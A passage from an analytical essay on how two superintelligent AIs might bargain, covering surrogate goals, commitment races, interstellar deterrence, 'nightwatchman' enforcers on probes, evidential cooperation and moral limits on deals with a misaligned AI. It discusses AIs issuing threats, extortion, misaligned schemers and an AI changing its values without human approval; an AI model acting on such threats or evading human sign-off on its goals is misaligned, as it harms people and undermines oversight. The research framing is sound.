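Payments make the method work about five times as often, but 71% of the improvements from the added method can help only one player. The other player has no reason to object to these improvements or to put any effort into them. Using payments also means assuming that players can transfer utility without loss or limit. P and S could transfer metal, but two AIs that valued different things might have no common currency.

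The 46.3% figure shows that the available kinds of commitment matter a great deal. It doesn't estimate how often superintelligences could use the method, because random payoffs don't resemble a bargaining problem in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Trusting a remedy and agreeing on one

A remedy can fail because the other side doesn't believe it. P won't threaten a surrogate goal if P suspects that S's real decision-maker doesn't care about that goal. The fallback requires even more trust, because P has to verify what S would have demanded if P had refused to take part. P can't verify this by watching S, since that situation never happens. Reading S's code might work, if P can understand it. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals will be easier to check, because P might need to verify only the change to the successor's goals.

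*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies a less demanding kind of commitment, which others can verify after the fact. This would reveal cheating without requiring one superintelligence to read the other's mind beforehand, but it deters cheating only if the cheated side can still respond. The paper also shows that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard in some settings.

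The AIs can also disagree about which remedy to use. Suppose both demand 0.6, and P proposes a fallback worth 0.50 to itself and 0.40 to S, while S proposes the reverse. If each insists on its own proposal, they still fight. In the random games where payments allowed both players to gain, the players preferred different improvements about 63% of the time. When the players instead gave their representatives different goals, they disagreed in this way only about 3% of the time, though improvements were much rarer overall.

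DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found a partial solution. Each AI offers a set of fallbacks that excludes any giving its rival more than the rival would get by conceding. P and S would each accept any fallback that gave the other at most 0.40. Both sets include the outcome that gives each AI 0.40, so they can agree on it. This guarantees that each AI does at least as well as it would have by conceding completely.

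The proof assumes that the AIs commit independently and have suitable beliefs about rivals that refuse to take part. Such a rival might still treat everyone who offers fallbacks as soft and demand more from them. P can withhold the fallback from any rival that does this, which should remove the incentive to do so, but a rival that committed early might not respond to it. DiGiovanni points out that one of the original algorithms offers its fallback too freely and needs revision.

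Developers might block these remedies by accident. For example, a developer could forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult humans, but this exception would need careful checking.

Some readers of his agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't discover all this themselves. He expects they probably would, but worries that earlier AIs or humans might already have made incompatible commitments. He found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of explanation. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to test models for commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update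 2026* reported some first evaluations and a benchmark under construction, but the group had very few people working on them.

### Tests with agents that can commit

Researchers could have AI agents from different developers choose between demanding 0.6 and 0.4, with real, binding commitments and a delay before either agent could see the other's choice. They should vary what the agents believe about their rivals. If more capable agents still committed to 0.6 whenever they thought a clash was less than 50% likely, greater intelligence alone wouldn't be preventing commitment races. If separately trained agents came to follow Yudkowsky's rule, or settled on the same demands without being told to, the optimists would have a much stronger case.

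The same agents could then play the game with the fallback in place. The important measurement is how often they demand 0.6 before and after they learn about the fallback, because a large increase would cancel its benefit. To test surrogate goals, a second agent should choose which threat to make after having the chance to inspect the first agent. If the second agent switched to harmless threats and the first still gave in at the same rate, the remedy would have passed a test that the 2026 experiment did not include.

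## Bargaining across interstellar distances

So far, P and S have been close enough to talk, inspect each other and react without much delay. If P held the Solar System and S held Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, a message and its reply would take almost nine years. If S held the Andromeda galaxy, the exchange would take five million years. As far as anyone knows, nothing travels faster than light, so greater intelligence can't shorten these delays.

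A target also gets little warning of an attack: at most, the difference between the fleet's travel time and the time light takes to cover the same distance.

| S's distance from P | Message and reply | Warning of a fleet at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.37 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 8.7 years | 6 months | 16 days |
| 200 light years | 400 years | 22 years | 2 years |
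| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

The target gets this much warning only if it sees the launch. A laser attack gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the beam itself.

The middle row uses an estimate from *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013), which applies the theory of nuclear deterrence to civilizations around different stars. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbors would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker that saw a weak neighbor would be seeing it as it was about 200 years earlier. A fleet sent at nearly the speed of light would take about another 200 years to arrive, so the neighbor would have had about 400 years to change. Korhonen also assumes that neither side could verify the other's statements without a physical visit.

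### Offers that cross

Distance makes commitment races harder to avoid. An AI can avoid a clash if it sees its rival's demand before making its own. But if P and S are 4.37 light-years apart, one at the Sun and the other at Alpha Centauri, neither can see the other's demand in time if they commit within 4.37 years of each other. They also can't easily resolve the clash by giving priority to whoever committed first. Observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of two events if no signal could have passed between them, so P and S would need to have agreed on whose clock to use.

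Slow bargaining matters less to patient AIs. If two AIs are 4.37 light-years apart, each refusal delays the next offer by 4.37 years. If delay wastes 1% of the gains from peace each year, the AI that makes the first offer can claim about 51% of those gains, close to Nash's even split. If the other AI were in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, the same annual loss would leave almost nothing after one refusal, so the AI making the first offer could claim nearly everything. But if delay wasted only a billionth of the gains each year, a refusal from Andromeda would waste just 0.25% of them, and the AIs would again share almost equally.

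That calculation assumes the balance of power stays the same while the offers travel. If S is growing, it will be stronger by the time P receives its offer, and stronger still by the time P's answer arrives.

### Sending a copy to negotiate

P could send S a full copy of itself with authority to make a deal. The copy and S could exchange offers in seconds, and S could examine the copy as closely as it liked.

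But the copy's ship might alarm S. By Korhonen's figures, each ton of spacecraft at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 131 billion tons of TNT, about 20 times the world's nuclear arsenal. P could send the copy as a radio signal instead, but S would then have to run a program from a potential enemy. S would want to run it inside a sealed box like the one DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed for conditional disclosure.

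If S can understand the copy, it learns what this mind wants and which promises it would keep, but not whether the mind is really like P. P could have built a gentler AI as its envoy and given it false memories, so that it sincerely believed it was a copy of P.

Even a perfect copy shows only what P wanted when the copy left. P may have since rewritten its goals or lost power to another AI. A later assurance that nothing had changed wouldn't help, because a usurper could send the same one.

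Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a new ruler or a change of goals makes P's home reject the deal. The cumulative risk is 0.4% by the time a signal reaches Alpha Centauri, but 18% after 200 years. For S in Andromeda to be 90% confident that the copy still represented P on arrival, the annual risk would have to be below about one in 24 million. Digital minds can keep exact backups and correct errors, so a superintelligence might be that stable, but S would have to take this on trust.

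The copy can also weaken P's position. S could run it thousands of times to find the lowest offer it would accept, then offer P barely more than the 0.48 it expects from war. P and S could exchange copies so that both face this risk, but then they would negotiate at both ends and might produce two different treaties. To prevent that, they would have to choose one location in advance or run the same negotiating program on the same data in both places.

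### Deals made at the frontier

If P and S have both spread to many stars, their forces may meet between their homes. Those forces could negotiate and carry out a deal on the spot. P's force could withdraw from a star while S's force watched, and each could count the other's nearby ships.

Neither P nor S could show what its home was building. If P's home rejected the deal, it could send a larger fleet. S could place outposts along the route to reduce its chance of missing a launch, but their alarms would travel no faster than the light from the launch, so the outposts couldn't increase the maximum warning time.

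A human ruler might worry that a distant governor would pursue his own interests. P can avoid this at first by giving its frontier force exactly its own goals, but their goals may later diverge. Korhonen points out that a home world and its colonies could come to fear each other just as two species might. If that happened, S could have a treaty with P's frontier force while at war with P's home.

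The frontier is also a good place to build a joint successor, since both sides can watch the work. Each side would then replace its own hardware with hardware running the successor, as in the gradual handover described earlier.

Joint construction would let both sides see what the successor was like when it left the frontier, but P would then install it at home, out of S's sight, and could alter it. The AIs could reduce this risk by making the chips at the frontier and sending inspectors with them to both homes. S would still not know for years whether P had destroyed its old hardware, and might never learn about a hidden reserve.

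### A border fixed in advance

P and S could agree on a border without exchanging any messages if each adopted an obvious rule, such as stopping halfway. Neither would need to understand the other's mind, and each could watch its own side for the other's activity. The rule sets where each AI should stop, but neither has proof that the other will, and a much stronger P might refuse to accept half.

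They could instead let each AI keep whatever it reaches first. Suppose both expand along the line between them at 90% of light speed, and P starts a year earlier. P would cover 60% of the distance before they met. The head start would give P ten percentage points more than an even split, so each AI would have a strong reason to hurry.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that such a race could waste much of what the settlers wanted. They might use up a star's energy to send out more probes or make them slightly faster, and the race would favor AIs that wanted only to expand. The paper leaves open how much of a star's energy could be spent this way. A halfway border would remove the incentive to race if both sides trusted it.

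AIs that start on the same planet have a better option, because they can make and enforce a deal before any ships leave. Forethought develops a suggestion from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until that year. Every probe would carry a "nightwatchman", an AI strong enough to overpower anything the probe's colony could build. It would inspect large computers and factories, stop the colony from seizing others' territory, and block any new probe that lacked its own nightwatchman. It could also enforce agreements such as the AI Futures Project's 50–25–25 division of space or contracts between distant colonies.

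Forethought wants an enforcer in every system because punishment from far away would come too late. News that someone had conquered a galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbors, and each neighbor might prefer to leave the punishment to others. Jordan Stone makes a broader case for strong governance in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), arguing that one of many independent systems would almost inevitably cause a catastrophe that destroyed the galaxy. Nobody knows whether physics allows such a catastrophe. If each of 100,000 systems had a one-in-a-million chance per century of causing one, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% in the first century and 63% within a thousand years.

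The nightwatchmen could themselves cause a catastrophe if they all had the same flaw. Using different designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each design had an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of at least one flawed design among ten would be almost 10%. Forethought also worries about fixing the rules too early, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach.

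P and S can't use this plan if they arose around different stars and have already settled them. Each would have to let an AI designed partly by its rival become the strongest power in its own territory.

### Does attack or defense have the advantage?

Any border is easier to keep if neither side would gain by attacking across it. The philosopher Phil Torres argued that space colonies would become too different to trust each other and, with no government above them, would live in constant fear of war. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance and supplies. They could also destroy whatever the attackers came to take, and the attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere.

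That last point would only postpone a conflict between P and S, because both want every star. But the reply usefully distinguishes between distances. Delays of hours within one planetary system are trivial, and delays of years between nearby stars are comparable to those of ancient empires. According to the reply, some of the consequences Torres feared are plausible only when delays last millennia or longer.

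Millidge (2025) analyzes a war between two galaxies whose civilizations have reached the limits of technology. An attacker could combine the output of many stars into a laser beam of 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, with no warning. But an attacker in Andromeda firing at a target in our galaxy would have to aim using information that would be five million years old when the beam arrived. It could still hit stars, because they move predictably, but a habitat that changed course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

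Missiles could steer toward moving targets, but they would travel more slowly than light and give the defender time to respond. The defender could make them miss by blinding their sensors and pushing them slightly off course, which would take far less energy than the attacker had used to launch them. Invasion ships would be even worse for the attacker, because they would have to slow down on arrival, and their exhaust could make them visible for thousands of years.

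Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage between galaxies. The defender would have to scatter its people and machines among billions of moving habitats, which would waste energy and slow down any mind spread across them. A first strike could destroy most of what a young civilization had if it were still clustered around its stars.

Millidge thinks the two sides are much more evenly matched between neighboring stars, with only a small advantage for the defender. Suppose one of S's habitats at Alpha Centauri changes its speed by 10 meters per second just after the light that P uses to aim has left it. By the time P's beam arrives 8.7 years later, the habitat will be about 2.8 million kilometers from where P expected, ignoring gravity. A beam 300 kilometers in radius would have to cover around 85 million separate spots to be sure of hitting it. At Andromeda's distance,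 the same change would move the habitat a sixth of a light year. Habitats can therefore dodge lasers even between nearby stars, but planets can't, and missiles would arrive with much less warning than they would between galaxies.

Korhonen is more interested in what happens after a first strike. The attacker has to find the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid punishment by anyone else who finds out. Even if the attacker is 95% sure of each, and the four are independent, it has an 18.5% chance of being attacked in return. At 90% each, the chance is 34%. The attacker also can't be sure that a weak-looking target is weak, because an advanced civilization could build a decoy to draw out aggressors.

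Korhonen thinks such odds would deter most civilizations, since nuclear powers seem unwilling to risk even a tenth of their population. P may be harder to deter because, with linear goals, an 18.5% chance of losing a tenth of its resources is an expected loss of less than 2%, which the gains from a large enough conquest could outweigh. But a surviving superintelligence could do much more damage than that in retaliation, and a single hidden copy with a factory might be enough for it to begin rebuilding.

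If defense is as strong as Millidge believes, the disagreement point changes to one where each AI keeps the territory it has settled if there is no deal. Rob Wiblin, discussing the analysis in a video recorded in March 2026, expects the universe to become a stable patchwork in which whoever settles a galaxy first keeps it. The AIs would then bargain mostly over unclaimed space. An AI could still attack out of spite, even at a loss. All these arguments also assume that there are no wormholes or other ways around the speed of light.

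### Partition and merger at a distance

Distance removes some of the advantages of merging. A merged successor spread over several light years would be many copies, each making decisions with old information about the others. It couldn't quickly move metal from one system to another or gather its forces against a third party. The copies would have no reason to fight as long as they shared the same goals, but if the goals of some copies changed, a new division between them could appear anywhere.

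A partition keeps most of its advantages, and strong defenses would give P and S more time to respond to a breach.

Partition works less well for an AI that cares what happens in the other's territory, because it couldn't inspect that territory from light years away. But P and S care only about how many paperclips and staples exist, so they would probably find a partition easier to keep across interstellar distances.

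### Trade over long delays

P and S could still gain by trading after they had divided space. Krugman describes *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (2010, first written in 1978) as a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject. His main question is how to charge interest on a cargo when less time passes on the ship than on the planets.

A round trip to Alpha Centauri at 99% of light speed takes 8.8 years by the planets' clocks but only 1.2 years by the ship's. At 5% interest, a merchant using the ship's clock would think the voyage worthwhile if it returned 6% more than it cost. The voyage has to return 54% more by the planets' clocks. Krugman shows that the planets' clocks are the right ones to use, because the merchant could have left the money at home in a bond, which would have earned 8.8 years of interest however little time passed on the ship.

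Interest therefore keeps prices on the two planets apart even if shipping is otherwise free. In this example, goods from Earth would be 54% more expensive at Alpha Centauri, relative to local goods, than they were on Earth. Interest rates would still become equal if the planets were at rest relative to each other. An investor could ship goods to the other planet, buy bonds there and later ship the proceeds home, and competition would bring the return into line with that on bonds at home. Krugman assumes traders can forecast prices perfectly. At 5% interest, a round trip to a planet 200 light years away would have to multiply the cargo's value by several hundred million, so only extremely patient traders would ship anything.

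P and S could trade without shipping anything, because neither cares where its products are. P could make staples in its territory while S made paperclips in its own, if each had metal better suited to the other's product. Suppose the arrangement uses up 1 unit of value a year for each AI and brings it 1.5. An AI that stopped contributing would save its 1 unit and keep receiving 1.5 until the news reached its partner. If it values the future less at a continuous rate *r*, and the news takes *D* years, honesty pays when

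e^(−*rD*) ≥ 1/1.5.

This holds at Alpha Centauri's distance if *r* is below about 9% a year, and at Andromeda's if *r* is below about one part in six million a year. A superintelligence could easily be that patient, so delay alone doesn't rule out trade that continues indefinitely.

The harder problem is detecting cheating. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth runs computers that produce pleasure, which Andy in Andromeda values, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, computers producing pleasure might look the same as computers running copies of Earl, so Earl could keep his side for millions of years without ever learning that Andy had broken his.

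### Cooperation without contact

Some parts of the universe may be so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues that agents in such places can still cooperate. He begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike but can't communicate each choose to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Each gets $38 if all cooperate but only $5 if all defect.

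A player gains $5 by defecting, whatever the others do. But under evidential decision theory, a player should cooperate if that choice is evidence that each of the others is more likely to cooperate by at least 5/38 (about 13 percentage points).

Oesterheld considers a universe large enough to contain many agents who reason alike but want different things. Suppose P wants paperclips, S wants staples, and neither can reach the other's region. P's ore yields half the average number of paperclips but 1.5 times the average number of staples, and S's ore does the reverse. If each makes what it wants, each gets half the average amount, but if each makes what the other wants, both get 1.5 times the average. Because P and S reason alike, P's decision to make staples gives it evidence that S is making paperclips. P gains from this only if it cares about paperclips it will never see.

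Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals to get the full benefit. They should even help agents who can do nothing for them, because P's decision to help such an agent is also evidence about the decisions of agents who can make paperclips but whom P can't help.

The argument fails under causal decision theory, because P's choice can't affect what S does, and P gets more paperclips by making them itself whether or not S cooperates. The argument needs evidential decision theory or another theory that lets P take into account the correlation between its choice and S's.

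Even an evidential reasoner might find that its choices are correlated only with those of near copies. If those copies also want paperclips, P has nobody to trade with. Oesterheld replies that agents can think alike about whether to cooperate while having different goals. He also considers that some agents' choices may be negatively correlated with P's, in which case P's cooperation would be evidence that they defect. P also has to guess distant agents' values, using evidence such as how evolution and culture tend to shape them. If it guesses wrong, it might fill its region with staples that no one wants. Oesterheld thinks these correlations matter much less between agents who can observe each other directly, so they would add little to a deal between P and S at Alpha Centauri.

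Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats the idea as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly who the other parties are. In a very large universe, what P does in its own region hardly matters to the total. P has to compare what it gains if agents with other goals cooperate with what it loses if other paperclip makers do. Suppose P thinks a fraction *q* of the agents who reason like it are like S. In the ore example, cooperation pays for P if

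1.5*q* ≥ 0.5(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be at least 25%. If nearly all similar reasoners want paperclips, P should make paperclips.

Treutlein also considers two kinds of agent whose goals have diminishing returns and finds that uncertainty can quickly shrink the gains. The figures below assume that each agent's utility is the square root of the resources devoted to its goal and that each kind is equally unsure how common the other is.

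| Probability that a similar reasoner has the other goal | Share each agent spends on the other goal | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As a partner becomes rarer, the gain falls both because that partner contributes less to the total and because each agent spends less on the other's goal. The gain falls more slowly if the goals are logarithmic.

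The agents also have to choose the same compromise without discussing it. Treutlein confirms that they must all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities to reach an efficient result, but objects to setting the weights by putting those utilities on a common scale, because that could leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He suggests Nash's bargaining rule, which many of them might settle on independently.

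To show that cooperation can be stable, he uses what philosophers call a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given what it suggests about the others' choices. Nash's solution is a dependency equilibrium, but so is every other outcome that improves on each agent serving only its own goals. The concept therefore doesn't determine which deal the agents would reach.

Nash's rule also needs a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, and it's unclear what that means when the agents never negotiate. Each agent could assume that without a deal the others would pursue their own goals, or that they would choose whatever most improved their bargaining position. The second assumption can leave some agents worse off than they would be with no deal, even though nobody has made a threat.

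Finally, a group of agents may do better by cooperating only among themselves. Treutlein shows that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable for this reason. If each agent's utility is a sum of what the others contribute, a stable deal exists as long as any group that breaks away expects the rest to respond in the way that is worst for it. If the group expects the rest to go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable deal. P would then have to guess which group similar reasoners had chosen to join, and could not find out whether it had guessed correctly.

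## Moral limits on a deal with a misaligned superintelligence

Suppose now that P is an aligned AI that uses its share of the stock for what humans would want on reflection, rather than for paperclips, while S is misaligned and still wants only staples. P still has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the stock. But P may now have reason to refuse some deals that it would gain from.

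One view is that parties with different values should trade whenever both gain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor, and both think the world is better for it. In another example, two coworkers plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Weapons that P and S build against each other cancel out similarly.

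In 2013, Brian Tomasik, a writer whose main concern is reducing suffering, argued on similar grounds for compromise between rival value systems. He thought a future without compromise could be many times worse than one with it.

Ord points out that a moral trade is only sure to be an improvement by the standards of the people who make it, and that it can harm outsiders. Someone who accepts absolute moral rules also can't agree to break them, however much the other side offers. Both limits matter to P, because the people and other minds that S might harm take no part in the negotiation.

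### What P's concern for others does to its share

P's concern for others changes the bargain in two opposite ways. In the table, P counts the deaths in a war as a loss of 0.10, and considers each unit of the stock that S uses to be as bad as a unit P uses is good. The last column uses Nash's rule, which here splits the gains from peace equally.

| What P cares about besides its own share | War is worth to P | P's share in deals that both prefer to war | P's share under Nash's rule |
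|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | 48% to 68% | 58% |
| Deaths in the war | 0.38 | 38% to 68% | 53% |
| Harm that S does with its share | 0.16 | 58% to 68% | 63% |
| Both | 0.06 | 53% to 68% | 60.5% |

Caring about the war's victims weakens P, because S can threaten a war that P fears more than S does. It also gives S a reason to make war deadlier. If P's expected loss from the deaths rose from 0.10 to 0.30, its share would fall from 53% to 43%, even if the extra killing did nothing to help S win. P can improve its position by protecting people before it negotiates. Shelters and backups that cut the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.04 would raise its share from 53% to 56%.

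If P cares about what S does after the treaty, the effect is the opposite. P becomes less willing to give up each unit and holds out for more. As with one-sided spite, the range of splits both would accept shrinks but never disappears. If S's share did ten times as much harm per unit as P's did good, P would still accept any share above about 66.2%, and S would accept any split that left P less than 68%.

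A bargaining range remains because war wouldn't remove the harm. S expects to hold 0.32 after a war. A deal that gives S slightly more than 0.32 does only slightly more harm than the war would, and leaves P with almost 0.68 instead of 0.48. An aligned AI that adds up good and bad consequences will therefore always prefer some deal with S to fighting. If P should refuse every such deal, the reason has to be something other than this comparison, such as an absolute prohibition or a policy of not rewarding extortion.

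### Worthless goals and harmful ones

Whether S's share does any harm depends on what S does with it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two fears about a paperclip-making AI that people often treat as one. One is that it will kill people and take what they own, and the other is that it will gain control of the future and fill it with something worthless.

To separate these fears, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who like paperclips, spend their money on them, and stack them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and people who watch bad television. He thinks being "nice" means giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. That includes not killing or enslaving them, and helping them on their own terms when it takes little effort.

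The group then becomes richer and more powerful by fair means, until most of the future's resources will become paperclips. Everyone else keeps a secure and ample private domain. Carlsmith would still consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs morally from an invasion, partly because distant galaxies don't belong to humanity in any meaningful sense. On this view, it would be much less serious for P to concede empty galaxies to S than to concede inhabited planets.

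His tolerance does not extend to cruelty. Parents may not torture a child in the privacy of their home, and he would apply the same rule to digital minds on a private computer. He would tolerate a galaxy of staples, as he would a garage full of paperclips, but not a galaxy of staple factories that run on suffering workers.

Unlike the paperclip enthusiasts, S might attack. Its claim to at least 32% of the stock rests on what it could seize, so P can owe it less deference than it would owe a peaceful neighbor. The same principle also limits P. If S had peacefully acquired 70% of the stock and threatened nobody, P could expect 48% from attacking but would keep only 30% by respecting the border. Under Carlsmith's ethic, P should still mostly leave S alone, whereas an AI that cared only about its own output would attack or demand more.

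Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* raises this problem in general terms. Good values may have built-in disadvantages against "locust-like" ones that care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. His essay also mentions advantages of good values. Tolerant societies attract talent, and secure borders save resources that people would otherwise waste on conflict. Those advantages depend on having many potential partners, so they may help P less against a single rival.

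S might also have interests that matter morally. Carlsmith considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an aligned superintelligence should carry out what humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. He asks why only humans should count if people already share the world with AIs whose interests matter. If having different values from ours were a reason to exclude AIs, it would also exclude many humans. He is open to including AIs that may not be conscious, because he doubts that our present concepts of consciousness are clear enough to settle this.

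But having interests that count doesn't entitle an AI to run the universe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this distinction in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI has moral value. People can think it wrong to mistreat an AI without being happy to hand it the future. He took seriously the possibility that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, for example because they would treat other civilizations as they would want to be treated. S's love of staples gives P little reason to think S would be a good successor, but it might still give P a reason to leave S something when S has no power to insist.

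### Agreeing to cruelty

In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2006) argues that negotiators may give up a lot of justice for peace but should never accept what he calls rotten compromises, agreements that establish or maintain a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. He defines humiliation as treating people as though they weren't human. The victims usually aren't parties to the agreement. At Munich in 1938, for example, Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war.

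Margalit thinks the Munich agreement was a rotten compromise because Hitler signed it. Handing over a German-speaking border region might have been defensible if a decent German government had asked for it, but Hitler rejected the idea of a shared humanity, on which Margalit believes all morality rests. S gives humans no moral weight either, so every treaty with S might be rotten by this test. But the test fits S badly, because S has no doctrine about who counts as human and would be equally indifferent to anyone. It makes more sense to judge a treaty with S by its contents, and one that gives S lifeless planets does not subject anyone to cruelty.

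Margalit's main example of rotten contents is slavery. The framers of the US Constitution accepted it in order to form a union, and they protected the import of slaves until 1808. Margalit's test is whether they could honestly have expected the union to end slavery sooner, and within a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the people alive now for those who come later. He thinks the twenty-year protection for the slave trade was at the limit of what this test allows. A treaty might similarly give S twenty years to stop using suffering workers. If those workers were digital minds running a thousand times faster than human brains, they would live through 20,000 years of suffering in that time.

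With harm counted as in the table, a 60–40 split with a cruel S is worth 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 to P. War is worth 0.16, and less once P counts the dead. An AI that maximized good consequences would therefore accept the split, but Margalit's rule forbids it.

He allows one exception in the 2006 lectures: a negotiator should accept a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty. That exception wouldn't cover this deal, because S expects to hold 0.32 after a war and won't accept less in peace. No split that S would sign therefore reduces the amount of the stock it can be expected to use cruelly, and the 60–40 split increases that amount to 0.40. The exception could apply only if the war itself were terribly cruel, or if S would treat its victims much worse after winning than under a treaty.

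Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, states the rule more strictly, as something to obey "come what may". But when an audience member asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said that dealing with them might be acceptable because it could be coercion rather than compromise. He had no general answer and wanted to judge each case by its facts. A superintelligence able to kill billions would be at least as coercive, so the strict rule may not apply in P's situation.

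Readers have also found the rule unclear in other ways. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* takes it to mean that a single clause permitting humiliation ruins a whole agreement. If so, P couldn't make up for one cruel concession with generous terms elsewhere. A review in Commonweal notes that Margalit nevertheless treats compromise with Stalin as more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, because he thinks Stalin's cruelty didn't attack morality itself.

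### Paying S not to cause suffering

P can avoid much of this dilemma if S is willing to give up the cruelty. Suppose S's most efficient factories use workers that suffer, and doing without these workers would reduce S's output by 5%. The treaty could ban their use in S's territory. S would then need at least 33.7% of the stock to match what it expects from war.

P would be willing to give up far more than before, because S's share would no longer do harm. War is worth only 0.16 to P, so P would accept any share above 16%. The bargaining range widens from 10 percentage points to about 50. The table applies Nash's rule and leaves out deaths in the war, so that the effect of the clause can be seen separately.

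| | P's share | Worth to P, after any harm | Worth to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S's factories never cause suffering | 58% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| They cause suffering, and the treaty allows it | 63% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| They cause suffering, and the treaty bans it | 41% | 0.41 | 0.56 |

The ban makes both AIs better off than a treaty that allows suffering. S gives up 5% of its output and receives another 22% of the stock. Unfortunately, the ban also leaves S better off than if its factories had been harmless all along.

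Ord saw this danger in moral trade. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord doesn't expect the problem to make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers were making things worse. P could likewise announce early that it will never offer anything in return for such bans. But the announcement wouldn't make a rival less cruel if it had built its factories before it heard of P, and P would have lost its best way of helping the workers.

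P could instead insist on the ban and bargain as though S's factories had never caused suffering. It would then refuse any share below 48%, and Nash's rule would give it about 57%. S would still get 0.41, well above the 0.32 it expects from war. But P would have to be ready to fight rather than accept a share of, say, 45%, even though that share is far better for it than a war worth 0.16.

How firm P should be depends partly on why the factories are cruel. S is making a threat if it designed them after learning what P cares about, but not if it would use suffering workers anyway because they save it 5%. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust, because Victoria has to believe that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal. He considers this much harder to check than whether Paul is keeping his side of the deal, and contract law can't help.

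P also needs to know that S is obeying the ban, because without inspection S could save 5% by ignoring it. P does better with 41% and the ban than with 63% and no ban, as long as the chance that S ignores the ban is below about 26%. This gives P a reason to prefer a merger, or at least a border close enough for inspectors to cross.

The ban wouldn't work on an AI that valued suffering for its own sake, because the AI would have nothing left to gain from its share. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes such goals as less likely; its guess is that most of the things a misaligned AI might plausibly want would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them. In that case, the main limit on a deal would usually be how many resources the AI demanded. The essay proposes letting a cooperative AI spend its payment in any way it likes that isn't harmful.

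### Refusing to reward threats

A policy against extortion could justify refusing some deals even if signing them would lead to no cruelty. If threats work, every AI has a reason to find out what others most want to protect. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that groups with different values could get much of what they each want through trade and compromise, but that threats could destroy a large part of the gains.

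When S made the war deadlier, P's share fell from 53% to 43%. P could adopt a policy of fighting any rival that builds a weapon just to worsen P's alternatives. P would get 53% whenever the policy deterred the rival, and a war worth only 0.18 whenever it didn't. The policy would have to deter more than about 71% of such rivals to do better than accepting 43%. Whenever deterrence failed, huge numbers of people would die because P had refused terms it could have accepted.

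This ground for refusal is weaker than a prohibition because it depends on how rivals respond. It also applies as much to a harmless S as to a cruel one. If P could adopt a surrogate goal that S found credible, it might avoid the deaths without refusing.

### *Three Worlds Collide*

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) tests all these principles on a single deal. A human spaceship meets two alien species at an exploding star. The Babyeaters eat their own children, who are conscious and die in agony. The Superhappies have abolished pain among themselves and have much better technology than the other two species. Human suffering appalls the Superhappies much as the eating of children appalls the humans, and the Superhappies intend to end both.

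The Superhappies propose that all three species change. Humans would lose the capacity for bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would take up art and humor. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious, and the other two species would adopt a harmless version of the custom. The Babyeaters refuse, so the Superhappies decide to change them by force. Akon, the commander of the human ship, accepts the proposal.

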